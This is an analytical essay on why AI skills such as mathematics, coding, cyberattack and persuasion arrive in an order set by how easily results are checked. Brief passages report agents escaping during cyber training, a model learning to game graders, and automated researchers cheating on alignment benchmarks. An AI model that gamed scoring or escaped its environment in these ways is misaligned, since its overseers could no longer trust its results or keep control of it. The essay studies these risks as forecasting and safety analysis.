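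## Which capabilities the mechanism predicts will come first

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that recent gains come mostly in skills where results can be checked easily and reliably. If so, the ease of checking should predict the order in which AI systems become good at different skills. Hacking should come before judging safety proposals, because a computer can confirm within seconds that a break-in worked, while experienced researchers often disagree about which safety proposals are good, so a laboratory has no easy way to train a model to judge them.

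### Eight skills in a predicted order

The mechanism predicts that a capability will come earlier if developers can check results quickly, cheaply, safely and with little noise. Doing very badly on one of these criteria can hold back a skill that does well on the others. For example, progress in designing diets could be slow because a new diet would take years to test.

Training proceeds in rounds, so a skill gets far fewer of them if attempts at it take a long time to score. Wei argues that AI has progressed much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because digital iteration is faster.

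The table gives ratings for eight skills and the date of the first strong result for each. A result counts as strong if AI did about as well as skilled people or finished work that would take them many hours.

| Skill | Delay | Cost of a check | Noise | Safety | Expected | First strong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Under a second | Almost nothing | Very low | Safe | Early | September 2024: o1 solved 74% of AIME problems |
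| Coding | Seconds to minutes | Low | Fairly low: tests miss some bad code | Safe | Early | January 2025: R1 reached a Codeforces rating of 2029 |
| Cyberattack | Seconds | Moderate: someone must build the target | Low | Fair: agents have escaped | Middle | By May 2026: Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more |
| Machine-learning engineering | Minutes to hours | Moderate: graphics processors | Low | Mostly safe | Middle | April 2026: Mythos Preview made training code 52 times as fast |
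| Scored alignment research | Half an hour or more | Moderate: graphics processors | Moderate: scores have loopholes | Safe on small models | Middle | April 2026: agents scored 0.97 where people had reached 0.23 |
| Persuasion | About a quarter of an hour | About £2.80 a listener | High | Fair: listeners may leave misled | Late | By about April 2026: AI beat elite debaters |
| Laboratory biology | Days to weeks | High | High | Poor for dangerous organisms | Late | None in a public controlled trial |
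| Conceptual alignment research | No dependable verdict | Hours of expert time | Very high | Poor: the direct test is to trust a powerful system | Late | None |

The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody has measured these skills on a common scale. They imply that cyberattack and machine-learning engineering should arrive close together, with scored alignment research soon after. Persuasion is the hardest to place in this order because its verdicts are quick and fairly inexpensive to obtain but very noisy.

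### Counting hits and misses

Seven of the eight skills arrived in the expected group, if a skill with no strong result yet counts as late. The exception is persuasion. AI beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, which ran between about November 2025 and April 2026, no later than it came to excel at cyberattack and machine-learning engineering.

Of the 21 pairs of skills from different groups, 18 arrived in the expected order. Twelve of those 18 involve mathematics or coding, which came before everything else. The other six pair a skill from the middle group with laboratory biology or conceptual alignment research, neither of which has a strong result. The dates therefore support a division into three broad groups but provide almost no evidence about the order within a group. Three of the strong results fall in or around April 2026, too close together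 to rank.

Even this modest success should be discounted, because the ratings came after the results. The dates also depend on when somebody ran a suitable test, and suitable tests are harder to build for skills that are hard to check. Conceptual alignment research might look late partly because researchers had no benchmark for it.

The dates also depend on which results are counted. Judged by contest problems, coding reached a strong result in January 2025. But in August of that year, METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents working on 18 real tasks often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood, so a stricter definition would give a later date. AISI has reported that, in its internal studies, novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Counting that as a strong result would put biology level with the middle group and reduce the hits from 18 pairs to 15.

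### A closer comparison within software

Comparing easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks within one field, using the same models, is a better test than comparing mathematics with biology, which differ in too many other ways. Ryan Greenblatt made such a comparison for software engineering (SWE) in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

He considered software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that in March 2026 public models with good supporting software could complete half of such tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. That is about 20 times the time horizon on tasks like METR's, and he had expected about 4 times. His explanation is that an AI system can write tests and then spend a huge amount of effort improving its program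 against them. Bad decisions do little lasting harm because the tests expose them.

Greenblatt also gave agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years each. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He then asked them to improve something already well optimized, a machine-learning research task that was also easy and inexpensive to check. They made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. The agents were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them, so ease of checking did not bring large gains when a task needed new ideas.

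These are one person's estimates, and he did not say what most of the tasks were. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered another explanation, that the tasks are easy to split up and delegate, as one might among a large team of people who each know little about the whole. Greenblatt notes that programs running across many computers at once, and programs built around difficult algorithms, are much harder to build piece by piece. If AI systems did badly on these even with excellent tests, that would support the commenter's explanation.

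Greenblatt's analysis also changes what Wei's rule should predict. Wei's rule is about how easily developers can train a model to do a task. Greenblatt points out that checkability helps again when the model is doing the task, because it can test its own attempts and keep going. A model can check some tasks itself, only its developer can check others, and some are hard for anyone to check. Greenblatt thinks the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two.

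An intruder can see whether a password worked, a programmer can time code to see whether a change made it faster, and an agent working on a scored alignment problem can submit its method to the scoring program. Checking results therefore helps with these three skills both in training and in use. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow before checking a result.

### Why dangerous skills do not simply come first

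The mechanism predicts that harmful skills will come before protective ones only where they are easier to check. The middle group includes cyberattack and alignment research that can be scored. The late group includes the laboratory work needed to make a virus and alignment research that requires judging a whole argument for safety.

Some of the early skills are useful for both attack and defense. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of systems that find software flaws, and therefore discusses whether automated AI research would affect how much defenders can use such systems before harmful uses spread. Repairs are also fairly easy to verify, because the attack should stop working while the program's other tests still pass. But defenders' progress depends partly on how quickly organizations install repairs, which training will not directly speed up.

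Safety concerns also restrain people less if they don't mind doing harm. A careful developer won't train a model in persuasion by misleading the public, but a fraudster could use each victim's payment as a reward. The ratings for persuasion and cyberattack are therefore more favorable for a reckless trainer than for a responsible one, although real targets still give noisier feedback than a sandbox.

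The more troubling gap is between machine-learning engineering and conceptual alignment research. Agents that speed up AI development could hasten the arrival of systems whose safety nobody knows how to judge. The size of this effect depends on how much of AI development is engineering. Greenblatt thinks most machine-learning research inside companies requires either expensive experiments or good judgment, so excellent performance on easily checked tasks alone would speed it up moderately before something else became the bottleneck. He nevertheless raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

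### Karpathy's addition: what laboratories care about

Verifiability is not the only thing that mathematics and coding have in common. In April 2026 Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, revised his account of why AI skills are uneven. At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia he described the cause as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". A language model wrote a summary of the talk, which he published, and it gives a rough formula:

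capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The four factors have no units, so their product is a way of thinking and can't be calculated. Multiplying them does imply that even a perfectly checkable skill will not improve if laboratories ignore it. Karpathy wrote on X that he was still not fully satisfied with the explanation.

A skill that is easy to verify can still improve late if developers pay it no attention. A one-line program can count the letters in a word, but models famously miscounted those in "strawberry" until, as Karpathy puts it, developers patched the problem. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, which makes the task awkward, but training can overcome that. The small model trained by Stojanovski and colleagues learned to spell words backwards. The failure most likely lasted so long because nobody had thought the skill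 worth training.

Differences between companies are further evidence that a company's priorities affect which capabilities come first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis in which Burnham found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly general capability. He named the other "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak mathematics and vision, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models. Mathematics and coding are both easy to check, so verifiability can't explain why one company's models would be strong in one and weak in the other, but the company's priorities can.

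### Data, demand and general ability

Karpathy attributes the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely to a decision to add many chess games to the pretraining text. But the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern. Essays and stories are among the most plentiful kinds of text, yet human judges did not prefer o1's personal writing to its predecessor's. Formal proofs in Lean are scarce by comparison, and AI systems now write long ones. Data probably explains more of the early history, when models could write fluent prose but failed at school arithmetic, than of the gains since 2024.

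Commercial demand may also help explain the order. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), says that coding and finding software flaws improved rapidly because they have clear, checkable rewards and because they are worth more to business customers, so companies assign most of their staff to them. But demand alone does not explain why competition mathematics improved first, since few customers will pay for answers to school examination problems. Nor does it explain why legal and management advice, which are valuable but hard to check, have lagged behind coding.

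These explanations overlap. A laboratory may care about competition mathematics because answers are easy to check and a rising score is a convenient way to show investors and researchers that a method works. Attention is then partly a result of verifiability, so an analysis that treated the two as independent would underestimate the effect of verifiability. Data on only eight skills is not enough to separate the effects of four overlapping causes.

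The strongest statistical evidence favors a single general ability. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores. That component was more than five times as large as the largest expected from random data (9.53 versus 1.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a figure of 75% in a similar analysis of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and suggests that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

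But these figures measure whether scores rise together, not how fast each one rises. Suppose five successive models score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on mathematics, and 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 on fiction. The two sets are perfectly correlated, so a single component explains all of the variation, even though mathematics gained 15 times as much. Progress can therefore be very uneven even when one general factor is dominant.

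The general factor may also have exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks, and a hard test of general knowledge. However, some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, and with five models a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89 could produce a result of 0.04.

A new model that improves sharply at some skills and not at others is better evidence for the mechanism, because a gain in general ability should improve them all. GPT-6 Astra made large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity and mostly small ones in predicting laboratory results, but one pair of models is suggestive at most.

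### Forecasts about skills that no program can check

If skill on checkable tasks carried over fully to other tasks, the capabilities predicted to come later would soon catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects most of it to carry over. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to disruptions such as a war over Taiwan, and the other half to tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

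Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, objected that this emphasis on verification suggested doubt that the models could generalize, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that models already showed substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He compared reinforcement learning to early pretraining, when GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, and GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to generalize. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as laboratories move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

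One weakness of the comparison with GPT-2 is that a collection of checkable tasks, however broad, leaves out the uncheckable ones. GPT-2's training data was a broad sample of the internet, so it already included essays, advice and fiction, the kinds of text that people later tested the model on. Amodei's plan includes rewards based on human judgment, which would fill part of the gap, but then the improvement on uncheckable tasks would not come purely from carry-over. His evidence also comes from models and training runs that outsiders can't examine.

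Patel made the sceptical case in his essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories were paying a whole supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argued that this would be wasted effort if a system that learns like a person were close, because the system would soon pick up such skills on the job. This is a good argument against forecasts that such a system will arrive very soon. It is less decisive about whether trained skills carry over to other tasks, since a laboratory might pay for Excel training simply because customers want the skill this year.

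Greenblatt's view falls between them. He thinks AI systems have poor taste and judgment in many fields, especially those that are hard to train with reinforcement learning, and that these are improving substantially more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. He also thinks taste currently transfers poorly between fields and, outside heavily trained ones, comes mostly from pretraining. By his estimate, pretraining is progressing perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, so a gain in judgment that would take one year at the overall pace would take two or three. He thinks unusually fast progress in pretraining could shorten this lag of a few years.

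*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, similarly argues that models often work well outside the tasks they trained on, though less well than on those tasks, and that more work is checkable than it seems if every checkable part of a bigger job counts. Researchers also disagree about what the gap implies. According to *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, some of them cite the contrast between strong engineering and weak original research as a reason to expect an AI research intern later.

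Karpathy doubts that carry-over is necessary. He told Sequoia's audience that almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, and that a council of language models could judge writing reasonably well. He finds AI-written code bloated and awkward, and when he asked models to keep simplifying a small program for training a language model, they couldn't. He suspects the training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one, and sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one. Experience with rubrics suggests this will be harder than it sounds, since a model trained to score well with a panel of graders learned to write longer and less accurate answers.

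In experiments on small models, training with answer keys improved conversation, but less than half as much as training on chat did, which favors Greenblatt's intermediate position.

### Choosing which environments to build

If laboratories' choices shape the order, people can change it by changing what they build. The cost of building is one lever, and it is falling for some tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes software that writes training tasks for AI systems that operate a computer screen. Each task includes a starting state E₀, a finished state E* that the task generator knows how to reach, and a verifier R that must satisfy

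R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

This rules out a verifier that passes an untouched computer or fails a correct solution, but little else. If the task is to file an expense claim, a verifier that only checked for a new file in the right folder would avoid both errors but still accept a claim for the wrong amount. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage, which tries to break each verifier and repairs it.

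Automation of this kind helps most where a computer can check the result, so on its own it would widen the lead of skills that are already ahead. Environments for research are harder to build. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that checking what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability. It points out that if an agent searches an old copy of the web, the reward would encourage it to report outdated facts with confidence, even if its actions were recorded exactly.

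People outside the laboratories could also build these capabilities. Karpathy advises founders to find valuable fields that the laboratories have neglected and where results can be checked, and to train models on them. Someone who wanted a model with a harmful skill could do the same, starting from a capable open model.

### Withholding environments and controlling access

Developers can slow AI progress on a skill by declining to build training environments for it, but only if models don't learn the skill another way, as they probably do with hacking through general coding ability. Withholding environments should work better for laboratory biology, where practice requires a physical laboratory and programming skill is a poor substitute. It could also help with persuasion, where Hackenburg and colleagues have already withheld most of their transcripts.

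*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for the opposite policy. Models learned to repair software once environments with automatic checks became available, and the paper predicts that attack agents will likewise move from fixed procedures to trained behavior. It concludes that defenders should build such agents first and use them to find flaws before attackers do. The argument is plausible if attackers will develop these agents anyway, but the paper reports no experiment showing that defenders would gain more than attackers. Training the agents is also risky, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

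Another approach leaves training unchanged and controls who can use the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses three ways to give cyber defenders an advantage: promoting access, managing access, or denying access by default. Companies can apply such rules without knowing which part of training produced a capability. But restricting access doesn't change when the capability arrives, and defenders keep their advantage only until another developer releases a comparable model with fewer restrictions.

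### Paying for more scored alignment problems

The most direct way to bring alignment research forward is to turn more of it into problems that can be scored. In *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, Kim proposes general alignment benchmarks for automated researchers to optimize, with separate tests for qualities such as honesty and stable goals. He argues that improving today's alignment methods may matter little if automated researchers later make a year's progress in a day. Good benchmarks should keep their value, because making them requires deep understanding that may be hard to automate.

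The costs in the study by Chen and colleagues support spending on benchmarks over spending on agents. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost $960, excluding graphics processors. The same money would pay one of the study's human researchers for 6.4 hours, and people are likely to need longer than that to choose and check a good set of tests for one behavior. Spending more on agents alone would therefore produce more attempts at problems that already have scores, while spending on tests could add new scored problems.

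Kim raises serious objections to his own proposal. An automated researcher will look for ways to cheat on any benchmark, and detecting this is close to the alignment problem itself. Researchers can plant loopholes and see whether a system exploits them, but to catch a system that cheats better than any person, they would need loopholes more intricate and realistic than people can design. He concludes that trustworthy AI systems would have to help, and that the benchmarks would need to be renewed continually.

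Better alignment methods can also speed up AI in general. Kim's example is RLHF, which was proposed in 2017 and proved crucial five years later for making language models useful. A benchmark for following instructions honestly would improve commercial products as well as safety, so funding it might bring forward the systems it was meant to prepare for. Kim thinks the benefit for aligning later systems outweighs this risk. That argument is more convincing for tests of deception and hidden goals, which add less to a product's appeal than tests of helpfulness.

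His last worry is that finding a way to align one system might require a more capable system, which people would have to trust without having aligned it. The nearest test so far is Claude Sonnet 5's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which is mildly encouraging, though Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable.
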